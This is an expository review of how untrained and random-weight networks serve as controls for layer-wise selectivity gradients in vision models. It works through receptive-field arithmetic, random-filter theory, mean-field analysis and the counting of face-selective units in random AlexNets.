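# Untrained and random-weight networks as baselines for layer-by-layer selectivity

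## What a selectivity gradient is and what an untrained network controls for

A deep neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sound, through a stack of processing stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, simple model neurons that each turn their inputs into one number. In networks that classify photographs, units in late layers tend to respond to more complicated or more specific things than units in early layers, and late layers tend to resemble later areas of the brain's visual system. Researchers often take both patterns as signs that training on a large set of labelled images has built up feature detectors stage by stage. But the network's design, meaning the number of layers, the connections between them and the operations in each, also shapes the responses, even before training. An untrained network has the same design but random weights, so its responses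 show what the design does without learning.

### Layers, units and random weights

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called a bias. Most networks then apply rectification (ReLU), which replaces any negative result with zero. Without this step, extra layers would add nothing to what the network can compute, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

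In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input from a small patch of the layer below, and the layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. The outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel. A pooling layer then summarises small neighbourhoods, usually by keeping the largest value in each, which makes the response depend less on exact position. Because each stage combines input from a patch of the one below, a unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, grows with depth whatever the weights are.

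Much of the work on untrained networks uses AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, liken these filters to the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, which respond to a line of one orientation at one place, and the pooling units to complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, count 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 channels on a 13 by 13 grid. They treat each position separately because units with the same filter differed in selectivity from place to place. Other groups average each channel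 over its positions first, so their "units" are channels.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the classification error, typically over a million or more labelled images. An untrained network keeps its random starting weights. Baek and colleagues drew theirs from a distribution with mean zero and a variance of 1/*n*, where *n* is the previous layer's unit count. With this choice, the signal entering each unit has roughly the same strength however many inputs the unit has. If a unit has *n* inputs of typical squared size *q*, each product of weight and input contributes a variance of *q/n*, so the *n* products together contribute *q*.

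### Two forms of the claim

A selectivity gradient is a systematic change in selectivity from early to late layers. A claim of a gradient can be about the units themselves. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) ran a million images through an 11-layer network trained on natural images without labels, and picked out the images that drove each channel most strongly up or down. Early channels responded to edges, orientations and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

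Judging such pictures by eye is loose, and other work puts a number on each layer. Liu, Zhen and Liu (2020), in *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured population sparseness, which is near 0 when all units in a layer respond equally to an object category and near 1 when only a few respond. In trained AlexNet the index rose with depth, with a rank correlation of 0.40 between layer and sparseness, though the first layer sat slightly above its neighbours. (Sparseness is a close relative of selectivity and not the same thing: it compares many units on one category, where a selectivity index compares many stimuli on one unit.)

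The other form of the claim concerns the brain. Visual signals in the cortex pass from area V1 through V2 and V4 to the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which responds to objects. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, identified which of a trained network's eight layers best predicted each small piece of one person's visual cortex. The average best layer was 1.8 for V1, 2.3 for V2, 3.0 for V4 and 4.9 for LOC. This pattern is the layer-to-area ordering. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* reports a more recent example, obtained with a different method, but not every method produces the ordering. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* fed brain activity into a trained network, scored the resulting classifications, and found that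 even V1 worked best with a late layer.

One form can occur without the other. For example, a late layer may predict LOC well because its receptive fields are about the right size, even though none of its units is selective for any object.

### A graded series, from scrambled to intact

Graded stimuli test the claim about units more sharply. Cutting photographs of faces into small patches and shuffling them preserves the local parts but destroys their arrangement. Texforms, a second altered version, keep the statistics of the local texture but disrupt the overall form. Both can be compared with the intact photographs. A unit that responds to an eye-like patch should respond about equally to shuffled and intact faces, while a unit that depends on the arrangement should respond much more to the intact ones. If the measurement is repeated in every layer, a selectivity gradient would appear as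 a growing gap between responses to the intact and altered images.

Baek and colleagues used these three kinds of image to test whether the face-selective units they had found in an untrained AlexNet responded to whole faces or to parts. The units responded most strongly to intact faces. This comparison does not show how the gap changes from layer to layer. In any version of the test, scrambling adds sharp borders between patches, which an early layer can pick up, so a difference between scrambled and intact images may have nothing to do with objects. The order of the two altered versions is also not obvious, since they destroy the overall form in different ways.

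"More complex" is also an ambiguous label for a scale. *Representations of naturalistic stimulus complexity in early and associative visual and auditory cortices* graded photographs and music by complexity and measured human brain responses to them. Sensitivity to the complexity of the photographs fell from lower to higher visual areas. A busy image gives an edge detector more to respond to, whether or not it contains an object. A gradient measured on one scale of complexity may therefore run the opposite way on another.

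### Two selectivity formulas

Most studies of face units reduce a unit's responses to one number. The older formula divides the difference between two mean responses by their sum:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{face}} - \bar{R}_{\text{nonface}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{face}} + \bar{R}_{\text{nonface}}}$$

A unit with a mean response of 3 to faces and 1 to other images has a face-selectivity index (FSI) of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. An FSI of zero means no difference, and 1/3 means the unit responds twice as strongly to faces as to other images. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports average FSIs of 0.63 and 0.64 for real neurons at recording sites in a face-selective region of two macaques. An FSI of 0.63 means the response to faces is a little over four times the response to other images.

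The alternative, d-prime, divides the same difference by the typical spread of the responses:

$$d' = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{face}} - \bar{R}_{\text{nonface}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{face}} + \sigma^2_{\text{nonface}})/2}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the responses within each class. With the same means of 3 and 1, the FSI is 0.5 whatever the variance, but d-prime changes. If the standard deviation is 2 in both classes, d-prime is 2/2 = 1, and the two sets of responses overlap heavily. If it is 0.5, d-prime is 4 and they hardly overlap.

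The label FSI refers to different measures in different papers. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* uses both formulas but keeps the label for the difference over the sum, whereas Baek and colleagues use it for d-prime. An FSI of 0.5 means a threefold response under the first definition and a difference of half a standard deviation under the second.

The difference-over-sum index can also mislead comparisons between layers. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to one face in a hundred and with 0 to everything else. Its means are 0.01 and 0, so its FSI is 1, the maximum, but its d-prime is only about 0.14. Adding a constant to every response also changes the FSI but not d-prime. For example, adding 10 to means of 3 and 1 lowers the FSI from 0.5 to 0.08. Layers differ in how often their units are silent and in their baseline activity, and either difference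 can produce an apparent gradient in the FSI. Before rectification, responses can be negative and the sum can be zero, which makes the index meaningless. Gale and colleagues tested the same formula on trained AlexNet, comparing each unit's best category with all the others, and found its values misleadingly high. The units that scored as most selective failed to respond to many members of their category, responded to many images outside it, or both.

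### Comparing a layer with a brain area

An encoding model uses regression to predict a brain response from a layer's activity. Güçlü and van Gerven used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each voxel and each layer, they fitted a weighted sum of the layer's outputs to the responses to 1,750 images. They penalized large weights because the first layer alone had 131,424 outputs. They assigned each voxel to the layer with the lowest error on images left out of the fit, then measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and measured responses to 120 further images. Predictions were significantly better than chance for only 13% of the 25,915 voxels. Accuracy was 0.42 for voxels assigned to the first layer and 0.16 for those assigned to the last, so even when a late layer is the best one for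 a voxel, it may predict the voxel's responses poorly.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network layer with the brain without fitting weights. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, recorded a layer's activity patterns for 92 images and computed the dissimilarity between the patterns for each of the 4,186 image pairs. They then computed the rank correlation between these dissimilarities and those measured in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, in each of 15 people. A high correlation means that images that evoke very different patterns in the layer also tend to do so in the brain. Because brain data are noisy, even a perfect model would score below 1, and the noise ceiling estimates the highest score it could reach. None of their networks, trained or random, reached that ceiling. An encoding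 model can give a few useful units large weights and ignore the rest, whereas RSA uses every unit's activity without reweighting it, so the same untrained layer can score well on one method and badly on the other.

### From the control to the conclusion

Güçlü and van Gerven analysed only a trained network in 2014, so the ordering they found could come from the learned weights, the architecture, or both together. Truzzi and Cusack raise this objection to the whole line of work, arguing that a network's responses depend on its architecture as well as its training. A gradient in a trained network is therefore evidence of learning only if the same architecture lacks it when untrained.

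An untrained control can sometimes show that a result depends on training. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* matched parts of the language model BERT to language areas of the brain. The match vanished in an untrained BERT, so neither the architecture nor the choice of stimuli could have produced it alone.

More often, the untrained network shows part of the effect. Passi and colleagues showed people a group of images that strongly drove one channel of the last layer in one direction, and asked which of two further groups matched it. Guessing gives 50%. People scored 87% on the network trained without labels and 68% on the untrained version of the same architecture. Of the trained network's 37 points above chance, 18 were present without any learning and training added the other 19. Without the untrained control, readers would have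 attributed all 37 points to learning.

Comparing the gradients of trained and untrained networks means comparing how selectivity changes across layers, not its level in any one layer. If a hypothetical network had mean selectivity of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three successive layers before training and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 after, training would have raised selectivity by 0.2 in every layer without changing the gradient.

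If the untrained network also shows the gradient, the trained network's gradient is no longer evidence of learning, but training may still have replaced the original pattern with a similar one built from different features. Subtracting the untrained network's gradient from the trained network's assumes that the effects of architecture and learning add together, and they may not. When Liu and colleagues kept AlexNet's learned weights but switched off rectification, sparseness fell with depth instead of rising, so the learned weights could not produce the gradient without rectification.

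### Kinds of control network

"Without learning" can mean several things in practice.

| Control | Removes | Keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh random weights | All learned values, including their distribution | Layers, connections, receptive fields, rectification, pooling |
| Permuted trained weights | The arrangement of the learned weights | The architecture and the distribution of learned weights in each layer |
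| Random channel mixing on fixed filters | Learned combinations of channels | The architecture and a hand-built set of spatial filters |

Fresh random weights are the most thorough control, but the result depends on the draw, so Baek and colleagues ran 100 random networks. This control can also remove more than the trained weights, because many networks include batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages gathered during training. An untrained network has no such averages. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), batch normalisation passed the untrained network's signals through unchanged, so the trained and untrained networks differed in scaling as well as weights.

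A weight-permuted network is a trained network whose weights have been shuffled. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, sparseness fell with depth (a rank correlation of −0.53 in AlexNet, against 0.40 in the intact network). The rise in the intact network therefore depended on the arrangement of the learned weights, not just their distribution. Shuffling only the biases also abolished the rise. Studies differ in what they shuffle. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* permuted every block of parameters, biases included, while *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* shuffled weights only within each filter, which destroys the filter's spatial pattern but keeps each model neuron's set of values. That shuffled network fitted the V2 recordings slightly better than one with random weights, but still poorly. Because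 a permuted network keeps the values learned in training, a gradient that survives the shuffle may come from the architecture or from the learned distribution of weights.

The remaining control relies on splitting convolution into a spatial step and a channel-mixing step. An ordinary filter combines neighbouring positions and different channels at once. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) found that networks learn much the same spatial filters in every layer after the first, across several image collections and even when the training labels were random. They argue that most of the learning goes into mixing the channels. In their tests, a network that kept its spatial filters fixed and learned only the mixing recovered most of the usual performance.

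Passi and colleagues built their network this way, with eight oriented wavelets (small wave-shaped edge detectors) and one blurring filter in every layer, followed by a step that mixes channels at each position. The untrained version lacks the learned mixing but still has edge detectors in every layer, which ordinary random weights do not supply. Some of its 68% may therefore come from those filters rather than from depth or random wiring. They also tried a network with only the last layer trained, and people scored 60% on it, lower than on the fully untrained network.

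## Mathematical analysis: what depth does to responses when weights are random

Some effects of depth can be calculated from the architecture, so an untrained network shows them whatever its random weights are. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer, and pooling over a random filter produces units tuned to stripes of a particular width. Depth can also reduce selectivity, because in wide layers with dense random connections, responses to different stimuli become more alike from one layer to the next.

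### Receptive-field growth

The width of a receptive field depends on two settings in each layer: the width of the window, *k*, and the stride, *s*, which is how far the window moves between one unit and the next. Strides multiply through the network. If *j(l)* is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring units of layer *l*, and *r(l)* is the width of their receptive fields, then

$$r(l) = r(l-1) + (k(l)-1)\,j(l-1), \qquad j(l) = s(l)\,j(l-1)$$

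with *r* and *j* both equal to 1 for the image itself. A window that covers *k* units of the layer below spans *k* − 1 gaps between them, and the receptive field of a single unit makes up the rest of the width. Pooling layers have windows and strides too, so they enter the calculation for AlexNet.

| Stage | Window | Stride | Calculation | Receptive field (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
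| Conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 | 11 |
| Pool1 | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 | 19 |
| Conv2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 | 51 |
| Pool2 | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 | 67 |
| Conv3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 | 99 |
| Conv4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 | 131 |
| Conv5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 | 163 |

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive an equivalent formula and list a receptive field of 195 pixels for AlexNet's final output. This agrees with the table's 163 pixels, because their figure includes one more pooling layer, which adds 2 × 16 pixels.

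Now suppose a researcher cuts photographs into square blocks of 64 pixels and shuffles the blocks. A receptive field of width *r* fits inside one block at 64 − *r* + 1 of the 64 possible horizontal positions, and at the same share of vertical positions. For Conv1 the share is 54/64 in each direction, which gives 71% of units. For Conv2 it is 14/64, which gives 5%. A Conv3 field is 99 pixels wide and never fits. (These shares are averages over all alignments of the blocks with the grid of units, and they ignore the image's outer border.)

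After scrambling, a unit whose receptive field lies inside one block still receives an intact piece of the photograph, but from a different part of the scene. Because a convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, the responses inside a block move with it, and their average stays the same. Scrambling can therefore change a channel's average response only through units whose receptive fields cross a border between blocks. These make up 29% of units in Conv1, 95% in Conv2 and all units from Conv3 on, so sensitivity to scrambling could rise steeply with depth even in an untrained network.

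The geometry determines how many units scrambling can affect, but not whether they respond more or less to the scrambled image. Nothing about random weights makes a filter favour the natural continuation of a contour over the sharp borders that scrambling adds. We should therefore expect the difference between responses to intact and scrambled images to grow with depth, but a growing preference for intact images needs another explanation.

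The share of units inside one block also depends on block size. With 128-pixel blocks, it is 85%, 37% and 5% in the first three layers and reaches zero at Conv4 instead of Conv3. Repeating the measurement with several block sizes would show whether a gradient moves through the layers as receptive-field size predicts.

The percentages are calculated as if every pixel in a receptive field mattered equally, so they overstate the effect of a field that only just crosses a border. Araujo and colleagues note that a pixel near the centre has more paths through the network to the unit than one near the edge. With two successive filters three pixels wide, the five pixels of the combined field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. In two dimensions, the centre has nine paths and each corner has one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the resulting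 influence as a bell curve that occupies only a fraction of the full field. Actual responses would therefore change more gradually than the percentages, which fall from 71% to 5% to zero.

### Why random filters followed by pooling are selective

A unit can have a large receptive field without being selective for anything in particular. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, investigated why some networks with random filters recognised objects nearly as well as trained ones. They analysed a unit that applies one small filter at every position in an image patch, squares each result and adds up the squares, which is a form of pooling. They then worked out which patch drives the unit most strongly among all patches with the same total energy (the sum of squared pixel values).

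The derivation uses the Fourier transform, which expresses any patch as a sum of gratings. A grating is a pattern of stripes whose brightness varies smoothly, with a certain frequency (how many stripes fit across the patch), orientation, strength and phase (where the stripes fall). Applying a filter at every position multiplies the strength of each grating by a number that depends only on the filter and the grating's frequency and orientation. This number is the filter's gain for that grating. Up to a constant factor, the unit's response is then

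$$p(x) = \sum_{\omega} |\hat f(\omega)|^2\,|\hat x(\omega)|^2$$

where ω runs over the gratings, $|\hat f(\omega)|$ is the gain and $|\hat x(\omega)|$ is the strength of that grating in the patch. If the total energy of the patch is fixed, the largest response comes from putting all of it into the grating with the largest gain. The unit is therefore selective for one frequency and orientation. Phase does not appear in the formula, so shifting the stripes leaves the response unchanged.

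A one-dimensional filter with arbitrary weights 1, −2 and 0.5 shows how this happens. On a strip of four pixels that wraps around at the ends, its squared gain is (1 − 2 + 0.5)² = 0.25 for uniform brightness, 4.25 for one full cycle over the four pixels, and (1 + 2 + 0.5)² = 12.25 for alternating light and dark pixels. At equal energy, the alternating pattern therefore produces 49 times the squared response that uniform brightness does. Shifting the alternating pattern by one pixel reverses the sign of every filter output but leaves the squared response unchanged.

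A random filter would lack this kind of tuning only if its gain were equal at all frequencies. Saxe and colleagues observe in an earlier version of their paper that independent weights drawn from a continuous distribution have a single strongest frequency with probability one. The result depends on pooling, because without it the best input for a random filter is a copy of the filter, which looks like noise.

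Filters in real networks usually do not wrap around the edge of a patch. For such filters, Saxe and colleagues proved that a grating produces a response within $4k^3\lVert f\rVert^2/n$ of the maximum, where *k* is the width of the filter, *n* is the width of the patch and $\lVert f\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. No patch with an energy of 1 can produce a response above $k^2\lVert f\rVert^2$, so the bound is informative only if the patch is more than four times as wide as the filter. Their illustration uses 6-pixel filters and 20-pixel patches, which are slightly too small to meet this condition. The best inputs they computed still look like gratings except near the border, so the tuning seems to hold even for some patches too small for the bound to be informative.

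### How much recognition performance came from architecture

Saxe and colleagues measured what random filters contribute to recognition by training a linear classifier on the filters' pooled outputs while leaving the filters themselves untrained. They tested 11 architectures with different filter sizes, pooling sizes and strides on greyscale versions of NORB (photographs of toys) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They then trained the filters of the same architectures for comparison.

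On greyscale CIFAR-10, a classifier using raw pixels was 28.2% accurate. The best architecture with random filters reached 53.2%, and the best with trained filters reached 59.5%. Random filters therefore achieved 25.0 of the 31.3 points that trained filters gained over raw pixels, or 80%. If the gains are measured from the 10% expected by guessing, the share is 87%. Saxe and colleagues give no single percentage, describing it only as "a surprising fraction".

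On the full NORB collection, their network with random filters scored 95.2%, compared with 96.1% for a trained network from earlier work. But the random network had 48 sets of filter outputs and the trained one had 16, so the comparison also reflects the larger number of features.

Saxe and colleagues found that training improved every architecture they tested, but the choice of architecture sometimes made a larger difference. In the earlier version of their paper, one architecture reached 89.6% on NORB with random filters, while another reached only 86.5% after training. The two networks differ in stride and pooling size, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that training lowers accuracy.

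The theorem explains only part of the random networks' success. It depends on applying the same filter at every position, so Saxe and colleagues also built versions with a different random filter at each position. These scored on average 3.8 points lower on NORB and 1.5 points lower on CIFAR-10, but still well above raw pixels. Preliminary experiments suggested that the nonlinearity and the filters' small size accounted for much of the remaining advantage.

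The theorem also covers only a single stage with squared outputs, while AlexNet stacks several stages and uses rectification and max pooling. It shows that a random network can have units that resemble complex cells, but not that selectivity increases with further stages.

### Dense random layers make stimuli more alike

Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when random layers are stacked. They considered fully connected layers, also called dense layers, with infinitely many rectified units and weights from a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. The similarity of two response patterns is the cosine *c* of the angle between them, which is 1 if one pattern is a scaled copy of the other and 0 if they are at right angles. One layer changes *c* to

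$$c' = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{\pi}$$

For *c* = 0.50, the square root is 0.866, the arccosine is π/3 and the result is (0.866 + 1.047)/π = 0.61. A second layer raises the cosine to 0.68, and the next three raise it to 0.74, 0.78 and 0.81. Two patterns at right angles have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer. The cosine stays the same only if it is already 1.

Rectification causes the increase. Before rectification, a unit raises the cosine if its weighted sums for the two stimuli have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. When the cosine is 0.50, the angle is 60 degrees and the sums have opposite signs in a third of the units. Units with same-sign sums contribute 0.61 and those with opposite-sign sums contribute −0.11, for a total of 0.50.

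Rectification sets one of the two responses of every disagreeing unit to zero, which removes their contribution of −0.11. It also silences the units with two negative sums, which halves the contribution of the agreeing units. It halves the total squared response to each stimulus too, so the cosine after normalization is 0.61. Part of this similarity comes from a positive average response common to all stimuli, which some similarity measures subtract.

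The formula can be extended to class selectivity with a short calculation. Take two large classes of equally strong stimuli, in which any two members of the same class have cosine *a* and any two members of different classes have the lower cosine *b*. Across random units, the variance of the difference between the two class means is proportional to 2(*a* − *b*), and the variance within each class is proportional to 1 − *a*. The typical d-prime of the weighted sums entering the units, taken as a root mean square, is therefore

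$$d'_{\text{typical}} = \sqrt{\frac{2(a-b)}{1-a}}$$

The table shows how input cosines of 0.70 and 0.50 change through the layers according to Cho and Saul's formula. The last column gives the share of units that favour one particular class with a d-prime above 2.

| Layer | Cosine within a class | Cosine between classes | Typical d-prime | Units above 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 4.2% |
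| 2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 2.2% |

Typical selectivity and the number of highly selective units both fall with depth, whatever the starting values. Because the formula's curve bends upward and reaches 1 at *c* = 1, each layer shrinks the gap between the classes proportionally more than the spread within them. Real classes are less regular than these, but the calculation shows that depth alone does not imply rising selectivity. If selectivity rises in an untrained convolutional network, a more likely cause is a feature that these dense layers lack, such as local connections, pooling or growing receptive fields.

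The last column also shows that some units in every layer strongly favour a given class by chance. AlexNet's fifth layer has 43,264 units, and 2% of them would be nearly 900, so finding class-selective units in a late layer does not by itself establish a gradient in selectivity across layers.

### Weight scale and the ordered and chaotic regimes

In Cho and Saul's formula, the scale of the weights does not affect the angle between two response patterns. In a rectified layer without biases, making every weight ten times larger makes both patterns ten times larger, so the angle stays the same. With an S-shaped nonlinearity, the scale determines whether depth merges stimuli or separates them.

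Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied this case with mean-field theory. In a very wide random layer, each unit sums so many independent terms that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution across units. From layer to layer, the theory tracks the variance of this distribution and the correlation between the inputs that two stimuli produce. It doesn't need the values of the individual weights, which have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where *N* is the number of units in the layer below. The biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$.

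Poole and colleagues worked out the example of tanh, a function that rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The strength of the signal settles at a fixed value *q\** within about four layers. From there, the fate of two nearby stimuli depends on

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2 \int \frac{dz}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}\,\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)\right]^2$$

Here $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity, and the integral averages its square over the Gaussian inputs. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical response patterns by $\chi_1$.

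If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime, where responses to all stimuli converge to the same pattern; above 1, it is in the chaotic regime, where responses to nearly identical stimuli move apart. Larger weights raise $\chi_1$, while biases lower it because each unit adds the same bias whatever the stimulus. For tanh, the boundary between the regimes lies at $\sigma_w = 1$ without biases and at a larger $\sigma_w$ with them.

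Whether a random network is ordered or chaotic affects its responses to graded stimuli. Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs, in effect a graded series that returns to its start, through random tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. In the ordered regime, the circle contracted towards a point, so the steps of the series became harder to tell apart with depth. In the chaotic regime, the circle became increasingly tangled and nearby steps moved apart. Both are systematic changes from early to late layers that occur without learning.

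The chaotic regime does not sort stimuli into classes, however, because the correlation between any two stimuli approaches the same value, *c\**, which is below 1. Pairs that start above this value become less similar, and pairs that start below it become more similar. Two faces therefore end up as different from each other as a face and a chair.

In the examples of Poole and colleagues, the correlation takes about 20 layers to reach *c\**, more than AlexNet has, so the speed of the change matters as well as its end point. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the remaining distance from *c\** eventually shrinks exponentially with depth. In the ordered regime, near the end point, each layer multiplies the difference between two stimuli (one minus their correlation) by $\chi_1$. After five layers, 59% of the difference is left if $\chi_1$ = 0.9,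 and 3% if $\chi_1$ = 0.5. At the boundary between the ordered and chaotic regimes, the decay is no longer exponential, and information about the difference can travel much deeper.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained fully connected networks of various depths on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Training worked only when information about the input could travel through the whole untrained network. An untrained control with a poorly chosen weight scale may therefore lose differences between stimuli that the trained network's starting weights preserved. A matched control needs the same architecture as the trained network and the same weight scale that network had before training.

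Rectified networks such as AlexNet do not fit this division neatly. The slope of rectification is 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, so the formula gives $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$ and puts the boundary at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. Above the boundary, the signal keeps growing with depth instead of settling at a fixed strength. The biases become negligible, and the cosine continues to rise as in Cho and Saul's formula. Larger weights therefore make a dense rectified network's responses stronger without making its stimuli more distinct.

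### Rising selectivity in random convolutional networks

In one set of measurements, selectivity increased with depth under random weights. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, generated 100 convolutional networks with one level and 100 with two, all with random filters. Each level contained convolution, a nonlinearity, pooling and normalisation. For each of the 32 units at the top of a network, a search algorithm adjusted an image step by step to find the one that drove the unit most strongly. The algorithm then searched at fixed distances from this best image for the images that reduced the response most.

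The response fell much faster in two-level networks than in one-level networks, where it fell no faster than it would for a weighted sum of the pixels. The two groups differed by 4.73 standard deviations on this measure of selectivity. The best images were also more complex in two-level networks, by 1.63 standard deviations. One-level units responded best to simple stripes, as the theorem of Saxe and colleagues would suggest, while two-level units responded best to mixtures of textures.

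These results are compatible with the calculation for dense layers because the two concern different kinds of selectivity. Tsai and Cox measured how sharply a unit's response drops around a single best image. A unit can have a sharp peak and still respond equally to faces and chairs on average. Their networks also had pooling and local filters, and the receptive fields grew from 11 pixels at one level to 21 at two, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of field size. Whichever is responsible, more complex preferred images and sharper tuning can both arise in later layers without training, so finding them in a trained network does not by itself show that training produced them.

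### What the theory leaves out

The formulas for dense layers are exact only when the layers are infinitely wide. Poole and colleagues found close agreement in simulations with 1,000 units per layer, but many convolutional layers are narrower. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 channels, and an average over 256 random filters has an error of roughly one over the square root of 256, or 0.06. The predicted rise in cosine from the fourth dense layer to the fifth is only 0.03, from 0.78 to 0.81. A single random network can therefore depart from the predicted trend, so testing the prediction requires many networks.

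The theory also idealises the inputs, describing two stimuli only by their strengths and the angle between them. Real photographs have structure that the angle does not capture, such as contours that continue across the image. The angle depends on whether the researcher first subtracts the average brightness. Without this step, two unrelated photographs have a high cosine because all their pixel values are positive. In a convolutional layer, the relevant angle is between the small patches that reach a unit, and it can differ from one part of the image to another.

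The theory does not take object categories into account. If two photographs of dogs have the same cosine similarity as a photograph of a dog and one of a sofa, the responses of a wide, dense random network will be equally similar for both pairs in every layer. The network can separate categories only to the extent that their pixel patterns already differ.

*Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a network with 100,000 random convolutional kernels per layer and reached up to 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But when the researchers searched for the images whose random responses were most similar to those for a photograph of a bird, most of the matches shared its colours and background but were not birds. A trained network returned almost only birds. This was a single example, but it shows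 how a trained classifier can extract category information from thousands of random features even when similarity between the random responses mainly follows colour and background.

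## Recordings from single units in untrained vision networks

Neuroscientists look for face-selective neurons by showing an animal several kinds of pictures and picking out the cells that respond most to faces. Baek and colleagues applied this procedure to AlexNets with random weights and found face-selective units, mostly in the last three convolutional layers. They were interested in how face selectivity develops. Monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face-selective regions, yet infant monkeys already have neurons broadly tuned to faces. In the untrained networks, both the share of face-selective units and their average selectivity rose from early to late layers, so a selectivity gradient can appear without training.

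### Face units in a random AlexNet

Each network received greyscale images from six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The objects appeared on patterned backgrounds with no recognisable shapes. Baek and colleagues matched the classes in brightness, contrast, object size and position, and in how closely images resembled each other within and between classes. Of the 260 images per class, they used 200 to find face units and kept the other 60 for later tests.

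A unit counted as face-selective if its responses to faces were significantly higher than those to the other classes in a two-sided rank-sum test, with p below 0.001. The test ranks the pooled responses to two sets of images and measures whether one set tends to rank higher. In 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in Conv5 met this criterion, with a standard deviation of 63 between networks. The table gives the reported share in each layer and the number of units it implies for AlexNet's standard layer sizes.

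| Layer | Units in layer | Share face-selective | Implied number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conv1 | 290,400 | 0.008% | 23 |
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 0.047% | 88 |
| Conv3 | 64,896 | 0.491% | 319 |
| Conv4 | 64,896 | 0.534% | 347 |
| Conv5 | 43,264 | 0.579% | 250 |

The share's increase is closer to a single step than to a steady gradient: it grows tenfold between Conv2 and Conv3 and then by less than 10% per layer. The gain from Conv3 to Conv5 is 0.088 percentage points, less than the standard deviation between networks in Conv5 alone (0.146 points), so some individual networks may well show a decline. The number of face units falls between Conv4 and Conv5 because Conv5 has fewer channels.

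The step coincides with the growth of the receptive field from 51 to 99 pixels, in images 227 pixels wide. A unit may need to cover much of a face before it can prefer faces to other objects. But the field grows by another 64 pixels by Conv5 and the share changes little, so field size could explain the step only if its influence levels off.

### How many units would qualify by chance

A two-sided test at p below 0.001 finds a difference in 0.1% of cases where none exists, and half of these false positives favour faces. If each unit had to pass one such test comparing faces with all other images, about 0.05% of units, or 22 in Conv5, would qualify even if their responses were unrelated to image class. By this standard, Conv2 is at the chance level and Conv3 to Conv5 are ten to twelve times above it.

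The criterion seems to have been stricter. Baek and colleagues required higher responses to faces than to images "in any non-face class", which most naturally means that the response to faces had to be higher than the response to each of the five other classes, tested separately. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, describe a rank-sum test with the same threshold in this way. The Conv1 result of 0.008% also supports the stricter reading, since it is only a sixth of what a single test would produce from pure noise.

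A unit is much less likely to pass all five tests by chance. The comparisons share the same face images, so with equal class sizes each pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5. If the statistics are treated as Gaussian, the probability that all five favour faces at this threshold is about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, only about one network in 70 would have any false face units in Conv5, and the 23 units in Conv1 are also far too many to be due to chance.

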